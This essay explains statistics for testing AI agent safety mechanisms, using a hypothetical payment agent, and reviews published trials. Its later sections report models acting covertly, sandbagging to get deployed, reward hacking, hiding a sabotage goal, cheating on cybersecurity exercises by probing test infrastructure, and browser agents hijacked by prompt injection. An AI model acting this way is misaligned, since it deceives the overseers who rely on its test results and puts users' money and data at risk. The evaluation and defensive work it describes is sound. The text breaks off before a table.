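Here ρ is the correlation between the two runs in a pair. If it is zero, pairing does not reduce the number of runs needed. If it is 0.3, detecting a halving of the 1% rate takes about 2,640 pairs instead of 3,679 runs per arm. The highest possible value in this case is about 0.71, which would mean that every failure with the check would also have happened without it. Then 1,230 pairs are enough, a third of the number needed per arm without pairing.

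Kotawala compared language models on public benchmarks and found that pairing cut the required sample by a factor of 2.15 in the median case. Rare agent failures may benefit much less. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing removes the variation between questions but not the randomness in each answer. Pairing therefore helps a lot if nearly all the payment agent's failures come from a few hard invoices, but not if the agent has the same 1% chance of failing in every scenario. Repeating each scenario several times reduces the remaining randomness. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

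For an approval check, the engineers can do better by recording the payments from unprotected runs and then running the check on them to see which it would have blocked. Since the check does nothing until it blocks a payment, each recorded run can serve as both the protected and the unprotected run in a pair, and the correlation between the two is as high as it can be. However, this method does not show what the agent would do after a refusal, so an agent that would have found another way to make the same payment counts as stopped. The method also does not work for safety training, which can change the agent's behaviour from the first step.

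Pairing has practical drawbacks. *Beyond End-to-End Success* ran its agents on 92 matched starting conditions, each with a baseline run, a run with the intervention and a placebo run. When the test infrastructure broke during one run, the study had to exclude the whole pair, and it reported how far the missing results could have changed its conclusions. Researchers can also miscalculate how many pairs they need when they use power calculators. Kotawala shows that with three of five common tools and formulas, users who multiply the unpaired sample size by (1 − ρ) get half the right answer, for instance 515 pairs when they need 1,028.

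### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose the check really halves the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%, and the company repeats its comparison of 500 runs per arm many times. Only about 7% of the repeats would find a significant benefit by Fisher's two-sided test. A significant result requires at least 6 failures in the unprotected arm if the protected arm has none, 8 if it has one, and 10 if it has two. Almost every significant result would therefore show a reduction of at least 75%, and nearly half would show no failures in the protected arm. The average reduction among these results would be about 1.5 percentage points, three times the true reduction of 0.5.

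Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a serious problem below 50%. Their example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for the other parents, a statistically significant difference. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth shift it by about 1 percentage point or less. Even if attractiveness had an effect of 1 point, a significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

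The problem is common in other sciences. *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) found that neuroscience studies had very low power on average and warned that this leads to overestimated effects. *Power-up*, a reanalysis of the same data, puts the studies' median power at 21% and notes that the original finding caused considerable debate. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared early biomedical findings with later meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Even when both found a significant effect, 43% of the early studies had overstated it by more than 100%.

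Noise can carry a result over the significance threshold, and in a small study, noise has inflated most of the results that cross it. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* therefore describes it as a fallacy to conclude that an effect must be large because a small study detected it.

Trying several mechanisms makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose the company builds ten versions of its check, each of which halves the failure rate, and tests each one in 500 runs. There is a 57% chance that at least one version has no failures in its runs. If the company reports only the best version, it will probably announce that it has eliminated severe failures, even though every version only halves them.

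If ten useless checks are each tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to work is up to 40%. The Bonferroni correction protects against this but requires more runs. For ten checks, detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate takes about 6,950 runs per arm instead of 3,679. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents take unsafe actions, applied the correction to 18 comparisons. It had about 252 runs per model and condition, so even before the correction it could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 percentage points or more. That is enough to study frequent failures but not a 1% failure rate, which a mechanism can reduce by at most one point.

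The Holm procedure is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni because it holds only the smallest p-value to the full Bonferroni standard and relaxes the standard for each one after it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of teams of agents that hand work to each other, used this procedure and committed in advance to adding no samples after seeing the results.

That commitment matters because stopping at a favourable moment also inflates the measured effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials, each with one interim analysis. In the trials that stopped early because the drug seemed to work, the true relative reduction in risk was about two thirds of the observed one. These trials recorded a median of 72 events, such as blood clots. To keep the average overestimate below 5 percentage points, a trial needed about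 250 events, whether or not it stopped early. That threshold may not transfer to agents, because it depends on how well drugs usually work, and half the simulated drugs had no effect. Still, the payment company bases its claim of a 100% reduction on only five events.

### Showing that two rates are about the same

Sometimes the company wants to show that a change makes no difference. Suppose a supplier offers a cheaper check, and each check is tested in 500 runs. The old check lets through 5 severe failures and the new one lets through 4. The difference is far from statistically significant, but that does not show that the checks are equally good. The 90% interval for the difference ranges from the new check being 0.9 percentage points worse to 1.3 points better, so the new check could easily be letting through far more failures than the old one.

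An equivalence test is the right way to check whether a difference is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends starting from the smallest effect of interest, as in a power analysis, and using it to set the range of negligible differences. Researchers then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a true difference above the range and one to reject a true difference below it. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that any difference is negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

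The range needs a justification, because a wide enough range makes almost any two things equivalent. Drug regulators have a fixed convention for generic medicines. According to Tomek and colleagues, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' absorption in the body must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The payment company has no such convention and would have to argue for its own range.

A narrower range takes more runs to test. If both checks have a true failure rate of 0.5%, a company needs about 13,600 runs per arm for 80% power to show that they differ by less than 0.25 percentage points. If it only needs to show that the cheaper check is not worse by that much, about 9,800 runs per arm are enough. The same kind of test can show that a check does not noticeably reduce how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. That usually takes far fewer runs, because a company can tolerate a difference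 of a percentage point or two in completed tasks.

### More power or a better test

The conventional 80% power isn't necessarily right for safety studies. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose at least 95%, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. For the same reason, they recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, reporting uncorrected p-values alongside corrected ones, and running equivalence tests whenever a result is not significant. One study they review found no significant effect with 8 participants per condition, which is very weak evidence that there was no effect.

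However, Vaccaro and colleagues are writing about studies of how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm, where missing a real effect may clear a dangerous model for release. In a trial of an approval check, missing a real effect means discarding a useful check, while a false positive means relying on a useless one to protect customers' money. The same reasoning about the harm from each kind of error therefore supports a stricter false positive rate for mechanism trials, and strict corrections when a team tries many mechanisms. Their argument for high statistical power applies more directly when a trial tests whether a change makes the agent more dangerous, as with the cheaper check.

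The engineers need more runs if they want higher power or a lower false positive rate. To detect a halving of a 1% failure rate with 95% power, they need about 6,440 runs per arm, compared with 3,679 for 80% power. If they keep 80% power but lower the false positive rate to 1%, they need about 5,970.

Before paying for those runs, the company should ask whether the test is good enough to justify them. As Kaur notes, adequate power cannot make up for what a test leaves out, such as the invoices with altered bank details. If the scenarios are biased, more runs narrow the confidence interval around the biased estimate without reducing the bias.

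Improving the test can also take less work than adding runs. If the engineers pick scenarios in which the unprotected agent fails 10% of the time, they can detect a halving of the failure rate with about 340 runs per arm, but they then have to defend the assumption that the check works equally well on ordinary payments. A more accurate grader also reduces the number of runs needed. If the unprotected agent fails 1% of the time, a grader that wrongly reports a failure in 1 of every 200 clean runs raises that number from 3,679 per arm to about 6,100. Having a person review every reported failure would remove most of those errors, and at these rates the reviewer would read fewer than 100 transcripts in a study of 3,679 runs per arm.

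## How much independent information a set of runs contains

The calculations so far have treated runs as independent. Suppose the payment company's engineers now test the approval check on 25 scenarios, such as a duplicate invoice or a supplier who asks for payment in advance, and run the protected agent 40 times on each. None of the 1,000 runs ends in a severe failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the severe failure rate, but that bound would be valid only if the runs covered 1,000 separately sampled situations, and they cover only 25. An agent that handles a duplicate invoice safely once will probably do so again, so the other 39 runs add less information than 39 new situations would.

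### Runs of the same scenario

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. If ρ is 0, every scenario has the same failure rate, so a repeat is as informative as a new scenario. Repeats add nothing when ρ is 1, because the agent either always fails a given scenario or never does.

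With m runs per scenario, the number of runs has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 12.7, so the 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 79. More runs per scenario would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which is about 83 here.

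A correlation of 0.3 is not unusually high. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieving facts from several documents. These correlations are for success at ordinary tasks, and may be different for severe failures. The payment company can't estimate ρ from its own clean test, because all 1,000 results are identical and estimating ρ requires results that vary. It would have to estimate ρ from the runs without the check, or calculate the bound for several values of ρ.

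| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% bound from the effective size | 95% beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 204 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 79 | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 25 | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The third column comes from putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent runs. Kaur points out that this is only a heuristic, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a spread that depends on ρ. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that all m runs of one scenario are clean is:

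(1 − p) × [1 − ps/(s + 1)] × [1 − ps/(s + 2)] × … × [1 − ps/(s + m − 1)]

Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before, because every clean run makes it more likely that the scenario is easy. The engineers raise the product to the power of 25, because there are 25 scenarios, and solve for the p that makes the result 5%.

At a ρ of 0.3, the beta-binomial bound is less than half the heuristic one, but it assumes that failure rates across scenarios follow a beta distribution. If the agent instead failed about a third of the time in 11% of scenarios and never in the rest, the correlation would still be 0.3 and a test of 25 scenarios would still find no failures 5% of the time, but the average failure rate would be 3.7%.

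The company can avoid these assumptions by treating the scenario as the unit. It then has 0 failures in 25, which gives a bound of about 11%, and no value of ρ or shape of distribution can raise it. This is a very weak result for 1,000 runs. The outside test of auto mode has the same structure, with 72 attack scenarios tried ten times each. Its 720 clean attempts give a bound of 0.4% if they are all independent and 4.1% if the scenario is the unit.

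### Fixed scenarios or a wider population

The 0.3% bound is correct for a narrower claim about the average failure rate on those exact 25 scenarios. That claim doesn't generalise to other scenarios, so all 1,000 runs count.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formalize this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They separate benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the builders happened to pick. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that tells customers its agent is safe is nearly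 always making a claim that extends beyond the cases it tested.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treat the difficulties as draws from a population. In their evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, but required more assumptions about the data. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but answered a given question more consistently on one set than on the other. The payment company would want to know whether its agent fails consistently on certain kinds of invoice or erratically, since it can block a few dangerous kinds more easily than it can fix erratic failures.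 It can't learn this from a test with no failures, because a mixed model then has nothing from which to estimate difficulty.

Many evaluators still calculate error bars from the normal approximation, the textbook formula that gives an interval of zero width after a test with no failures. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 independent questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and the formula does much worse when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 1%, 100 runs produce no failures 37% of the time, and each time the zero-width interval misses the true rate.

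Clustered standard errors, the usual remedy for repeated scenarios, also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Neither they nor the bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty when a test has no failures. The bootstrap redraws the observed results at random, so every redraw from 1,000 runs without a failure also has no failures.

Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian intervals, but for independent runs the Wilson score interval, an approximation that behaves well in small samples, did about as well. For clustered runs they recommend a Bayesian beta-binomial model, the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. It estimates ρ along with the failure rate, but after a clean test those estimates depend mostly on the prior. The prior in their simulations has a median ρ of about 0.59, and a company should justify that prior before adopting it. They also criticise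 the exact Clopper-Pearson interval as wider than necessary. This is a minor fault for a limit claim, because an interval that is too wide requires extra runs, while one that is too narrow can let an unsafe agent pass.

### More scenarios or more repeats

For a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to have more scenarios. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average over n scenarios with T runs each as:

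between-scenario variance / n + within-scenario variance / (n × T)

The second term depends only on the total number of runs, so if that total is fixed, the only way to improve the estimate is to raise n, the number of scenarios. In the paper's example with 400 runs, 100 scenarios with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 scenarios with 40 runs each. That example implies a ρ of about 0.83, higher than any measured in the paper, but with a ρ of 0.3 the reduction is still 61%. It is easy to treat all the runs as independent by mistake. The paper's own formula for confidence intervals does this, and so understates the uncertainty about the wider population.

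If the payment company divided its 1,000 runs among 500 scenarios, with two runs each, the effective sample size at a ρ of 0.3 would be 769 instead of 79. This requires scenarios that differ in substance. Kaur notes that test builders generate many prompts from a modest number of templates. If the engineers made 500 invoices by changing the names and amounts in 25 originals, they would still have 25 clusters.

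Repeats are still useful for finding intermittent failures. If the agent mishandles one particular invoice 5% of the time, a single run has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, while 40 runs have an 87% chance. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that ordinary benchmarks miss such failures. Broadwater first sampled three responses to each of about 90 safety prompts, then sampled the same prompts many more times. Models with similar scores in the short test had substantially different failure rates in the long one. Some of the gap may have arisen because the long test also used settings that make responses more random and counted gibberish as a failure. Broadwater also treats the responses as independent, but acknowledges that this may understate the uncertainty.

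Running each prompt many times gives a good estimate for the prompts the testers chose but little information about other prompts. The payment company could start with as many scenarios as it can write, then repeat the ones where a failure would be most expensive. If it also repeats scenarios because they produced a failure, it should leave those extra runs out of the overall failure rate.

### What counts as one trial

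Even a simple count of failures can be ambiguous. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't say how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640.

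An agent that makes 60 tool calls while paying one invoice has completed one run, and a safe ending counts as one success, not 60. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step depends on the context built up before it, so standard bounds for independent trials don't apply to steps. They suggest methods that tolerate dependence within a sequence, but note that nobody has yet extended these methods to the layered safety checks they propose. Separate runs that each start fresh avoid this particular problem.

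The same issue is more serious with adaptive attacks, so a whole campaign counts as one trial. If a security expert sends the payment agent 100 messages based on the same poor idea, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different attacker or random seed, and nothing may carry over from the first. Kaur considers counting the messages separately the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the statistics in its own favour. If five campaigns of 100 messages each fail, counting every message gives 500 clean trials and an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate. Five failed campaigns only show that such a campaign succeeds less than 45% of the time.

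### Checking that the test can find failures

A clean result may mean that the agent is safe, that the fake bank rejects every suspicious transfer by itself, or that the grader never flags anything. To rule out the last two explanations, the engineers need a positive control, a case where they know the test should find a failure.

In AI research, the control is usually a model that researchers have deliberately made faulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such "model organisms" to mice in which medical researchers have induced a disease. The payment company could train a copy of its agent to pay invoices with altered bank details and put the copy through the whole test, including the grading. If the test detects the fault in 18 of 20 attempts, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 99%, but only for that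 kind of fault. If the test never detects the fault, a clean result for the real agent is no evidence about whether it pays such invoices.

The faulty model has to resemble the real one in other respects. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), it should show the target behaviour reliably and keep its general abilities. A copy damaged by training might make blunders that any test would detect, making the test look better than it is. The paper's review of earlier work includes several well-known faulty models whose builders measured the target behaviour but did not report whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

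Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much evidence a clean result provides. The detection rate may also overstate how often the tests would catch a fault in the real agent, if the real agent recognises that it is being tested and the faulty copy doesn't.

### When the grader is wrong

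A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99%. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, of which the grader flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean runs. About eleven in twelve flags are therefore false alarms, and the grader flags 1.09% of runs, almost eleven times the true failure rate.

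In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe using a language model at Pinterest to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. They calculate that when the true rate of violations is 0.1%, a grader that wrongly flags even 0.1% of acceptable items will produce about as many false alarms as correct flags. They therefore tune their grader mainly to avoid false alarms.

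Having a person review every flagged run removes most of the false alarms but does not find the failures that were never flagged. After n independent runs with no flags, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n × sensitivity). For 500 runs, a sensitivity of 90% raises the bound from 0.60% to 0.66%, and a sensitivity of 20% raises it to 3%. The lower sensitivity is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grader for transaction agents in real use recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper argues that without independent human labels, a flagged rate of zero cannot limit the true rate, because the sensitivity is unknown.

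The sensitivity estimated from labels is also uncertain. If the grader catches 9 of 10 known failures, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%, which would raise the bound for 500 clean runs to about 1%. The bounds on the flagged rate and the sensitivity each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound has only 90% confidence.

When there are too many flags to review, the company can set a pass mark that allows for false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* does this for a parasitic disease by calculating how many positive tests are compatible with a low infection rate. By the same formula, a company whose grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity could accept up to 79 flags in 5,000 runs and still conclude at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A flawless agent would produce about 50 false alarms.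 With only 500 runs, the limit would be 5 flags, and a flawless agent would exceed it almost 40% of the time.

To estimate the true rate itself, researchers use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the correction turns the flagged rate of 1.09% back into a true rate of 0.1%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the grader's specificity were 99.1% instead of 99%, the estimated true rate would be 0.21%, and if it were 98.9%, the estimate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a zero produced this way is not evidence that there were no failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge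 Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the grader flags clean runs nearly as often as failures.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. When failures are rare, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the grader's specificity, the share of clean runs it correctly passes. If the company measures a specificity of 99% on 1,000 clean runs labelled by people, the corrected failure rate is uncertain by about ±0.7 percentage points, however many runs the grader scores. Measuring the specificity to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 labelled clean runs. For failure rates near 0.1%, reviewing the runs the grader flags is a much better use of people's time than labelling clean runs.

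The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate everywhere. An approval check could break this assumption by leaving refusal messages in the transcript, which a model grader might read as a sign of danger or of safety. The measured difference between the two arms would then partly reflect the grader's errors. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw grader scores produce too many false positives even when the grader agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

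Arawjo's software corrects for this using a subset of results that people have labelled, and requires at least 15 labels. That is far too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 15 randomly chosen runs would contain no failures 98.5% of the time, and without a failure the company can't use the labels to measure how often the grader misses one. The company would have to take known failures from the faulty copy or from runs without the check, and assume that the grader recognises them as often as it recognises failures that get past the check.

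Asking the grader several times does not replace human labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each answer to a reasoning question ten times. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The design effect applies to repeated judgments as it does to repeated runs. A standard statistical model that treated the judgments as independent underestimated the graders' total error rate in all 42 combinations of grader model, prompt and data tested.

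Some failures don't need a model grader. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts the violations that a program can verify and uses a model grader only for the remaining runs. Because the grader flags too much, the benchmark also calculates a corrected rate, but only as a check on the main result. The payment company could do something similar, since its fake bank records every transfer. A program can compare each payee and amount with the invoice, so the grader only has to judge whether the customer had authorised the payment.

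## Simulated trials of agent safety mechanisms

Developers run real trials with the same design as the imaginary payment company's. Many of the effects they report are far larger than a drop from 1% to 0.5%, so the main doubt is usually about what the runs measured, and less often about whether the effect was due to chance.

### Training models not to act covertly

Researchers call it scheming when an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a trial of a method for training models not to scheme. Apollo, which tests AI models, ran the trial with OpenAI. The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to cite and apply a written specification, which in this trial contained rules against deceptive or covert actions and guidance for cases where those rules conflict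 with other goals.

A run counted as a failure if the model acted covertly, for instance by lying, sabotaging useful work or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). The researchers used 26 evaluations to compare two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, before and after the training. The evaluations, set in software projects, companies and game-theoretic problems, put the models in situations where acting covertly would help them reach a goal, but never instructed them to do so. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. For o3, the absolute reduction was 12.6 percentage points and the relative reduction was 97%.

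Effects this large can be detected with very small samples. If o3's true rates were 13% and 0.4%, a study with 60 independent runs per arm would detect the drop more than 80% of the time with a one-sided Fisher's test. Apollo Research's summary gives the rates but not the number of runs. The number hardly matters for showing that the rate fell, but it matters a great deal for showing that the remaining rate is below a given limit. If 0.4% means 2 failures in 500 independent runs, the 95% upper bound is 1.25%, whereas 20 failures in 5,000 would give a bound of 0.58%.

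The researchers trained the models on one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules, and tested them on others, including sabotage and reward hacking (cheating on a task in a way that satisfies its checks). The models therefore could not have done well just by memorising the training cases.

However, the mechanism in this trial is a training method, and the headline results cover only two trained models. More runs of the trained o3 would measure that copy's rate more precisely, but training o3 again might produce a copy with a different rate. Although all the runs support the claim that these two models now act covertly less often, the sample size for the broader claim that the method works is two. It is reassuring that both rates fell about thirtyfold.

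Apollo Research also raises a problem specific to scheming, which is that training might teach a model to hide its misconduct instead of giving it up, and the results would look the same. Such training would lower the grader's sensitivity. For this to explain o3's whole drop, sensitivity would have to fall by a factor of about 32, for example from 90% to under 3%. That seems unlikely because the researchers could read the models' written reasoning, but concealment could explain part of the drop. Evaluation awareness could also explain part of it, since Apollo Research found that it makes o3 act covertly less often.

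The remaining failures were rare, but some were serious. In some, the model acted covertly without considering the specification, and in others it considered the rules and broke them anyway. Very rarely, it made up new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

The researchers also tested a harder case by first training o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor model. This version took many more covert actions, including ones unrelated to the goal. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the hidden goal, but the researchers still found cases of the model pursuing it when they probed further. They concluded that the method as studied is not sufficient for future models.

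### A clean result that did not survive further training

Safety training is usually one stage among several, and later stages can undo some of it. To measure this, the researchers gave the safety-trained o4-mini more training in capabilities such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still 91% below the original 8.7%.

The change was much clearer in one evaluation, which is meant to reveal whether a model will sandbag in order to be deployed when nobody has given it that goal. o4-mini sandbagged in 0 of 600 runs after the anti-scheming training and in 14 of 600 after the capability training.

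If the runs were independent, the clean result supported an upper bound of 0.5%. The later rate was 2.3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.9%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, since a model with a true rate of 0.5% would sandbag 14 or more times in only about three out of a million such tests. The bound could have been correct for the model the researchers tested, but it did not apply to the model after more training.

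None of the 14 runs cited the specification. In many of them, the model reasoned about how the evaluators would grade it, and it sometimes seems to have concluded that they wanted a low score. The final paper omits this analysis because the researchers had not had time to validate it, so the explanation is tentative.

The overall average would have been a poor way to detect this change. If it gives the 26 evaluations equal weight, a jump from 0% to 2.3% in one of them raises it by only 0.09 percentage points. Repeating the single evaluation would have taken little effort and been much more informative. At a true failure rate of 2.3%, 127 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A developer who relies on a test showing no failures therefore has good reason to repeat it after every later stage of training, and to look at each evaluation separately.

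### A defensive prompt against a coded rule

Some safety mechanisms leave the model unchanged. The easiest is to add a warning to the agent's instructions, and another is to write ordinary code that blocks certain actions. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* compares these two on a demonstration customer-support agent for a bank. The agent had to verify authorisation before reading or changing the records of sensitive customers. It already had a working check for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services were added later and never called that check.

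Microsoft ran three versions of the agent on the same 72 synthetic prompts. The original broke the authorisation requirement 8% of the time, the version with a defensive prompt 6%, and the version with a coded rule 0%. None of the three refused legitimate requests in this test. Microsoft ran a separate stress test with 72 longer conversations and did not pool the two sets.

Microsoft doesn't report the raw counts, but if each of the 72 prompts was run once and all are included in the rates, 8% must be 6 failures and 6% must be 4. The 95% interval for the original agent would then be about 3% to 17%, and the upper bound for the coded rule would be 4.1%.

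Because the prompts were the same, the results are paired. The rule prevented all 6 of the original failures and caused no new ones. If the rule had no effect, 6 changed results would all be in the same direction about 3% of the time, so this is decent evidence that it helps. The defensive prompt's improvement from 6 failures to 4 could easily be chance. The rule's advantage over the defensive prompt, 0 failures against 4, could also be chance (two-sided p = 0.125).

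So the 72 prompts alone don't establish that the rule is better than the prompt. Reading the rule gives stronger evidence. It takes the customer's risk tier from the record a tool returns and withholds the result if the tier is "high net worth", "VIP" or "restricted". The same inputs always produce the same outcome, however the user phrased the request. A programmer can test every combination of tool and tier, but not every sentence a customer might write. For the actions the rule covers, the engineers therefore don't need to estimate a failure rate from a sample.

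They do need to find out which actions it covers. In Microsoft's published code, the rule for reading records applies only to tools on a list, so it would not cover a new tool unless someone added it. The code also treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", so if a new service left the field out, the rule would let its most sensitive records through unless another part of the policy caught them. The original deposit-account check failed in much the same way, because its code was correct but did not run where it was needed.

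The payment company could write a rule that blocks transfers to any bank account that is not on an approved list. This would stop payment of an invoice with altered bank details even if the simulations had never included one. The engineers would have to check that the rule covers every way money can leave (transfers, card payments, refunds) and that the agent cannot add accounts to the list itself. Checking these routes one by one takes a few days of careful work instead of thousands of runs. If the engineers miss a route, passing tests on the others would not reveal the gap.

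Rules cannot detect some failures. In Microsoft's second comparison, for example, users claimed authority they did not have, and no field in the request distinguished them from users who had it. Microsoft tested two new versions of the agent, one with a stricter prompt and one with a classifier, on 120 new cases and observed no violations with either. However, the version with the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, compared with 27% for both the classifier version and the original agent.

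Microsoft does not give the split between harmful and legitimate cases, so neither percentage has a reliable confidence interval. At most 120 cases were harmful, so the upper bound on the violation rate is at least 2.5%. A bank would hardly accept an agent that mishandles 27% of its legitimate customers, even if the agent never gave in to a harmful request. Microsoft presents the results to illustrate a workflow for two tools it publishes, not to estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

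### A larger trial of defensive prompts

A defensive prompt can have a big effect in other settings. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating on cybersecurity exercises. The trial ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts, once for each combination, and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest one, a relative reduction of 74%.

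With 506 runs per prompt, those rates correspond to 167 and 43 cheats. If the runs were independent, the confidence intervals would be roughly 29% to 37% and 6% to 11%, which are far from overlapping. Runs of the same model or task probably resemble one another, so the real intervals are wider, but the drop is too large to result from that alone.

The results for individual models are much less certain. Kouremetis reports that the prompt increased cheating in four of the 22 models. With only 23 runs per model for each prompt, a rise from 0 cheats to 3 would have a two-sided p-value of 0.23. Some of these increases may therefore be due to chance. A company that wanted to use the prompt with one of those four models would have to run a larger trial on that model.

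Kouremetis also found that under the stricter prompt, models searched the web for answers less and probed the test infrastructure more. If probing is the more harmful kind of cheating, counting all cheats alike overstates the prompt's benefit. The payment company could have the same problem if its check turned many small wrong payments into a few large ones. This is a good reason to report failures by severity as well as in total.

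### Defending browser agents

The attacks that Trajectory Labs tried on auto mode were prompt injections, in which an attacker plants text to hijack an agent. Browser agents are especially exposed because they read pages written by strangers. In August 2025, Anthropic published the results of a 123-case test of its browser agent. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when the agent acted without asking for permission, and new safety measures reduced the rate to 11.2%. Simon Willison, a software developer who quotes the test, calls the remaining rate catastrophic and doubts that releasing such an agent is wise without complete protection.

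The first rate corresponds to 29 of 123 cases, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 32%. The second doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 123, since 13 would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%, so Anthropic must have tried each case several times or used a different number of cases with the safety measures on. If the true count was close to 14 of 123, the two-sided p-value for the reduction would be about 0.02. This is evidence of a reduction, but its size is uncertain. Willison's objection is about the limit, which the test shows to be high.

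Anthropic later published a larger test when it released Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic tested four models without safeguards, with the browser agent's original safeguards, and with improved safeguards. It made about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each combination of model and safeguards. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

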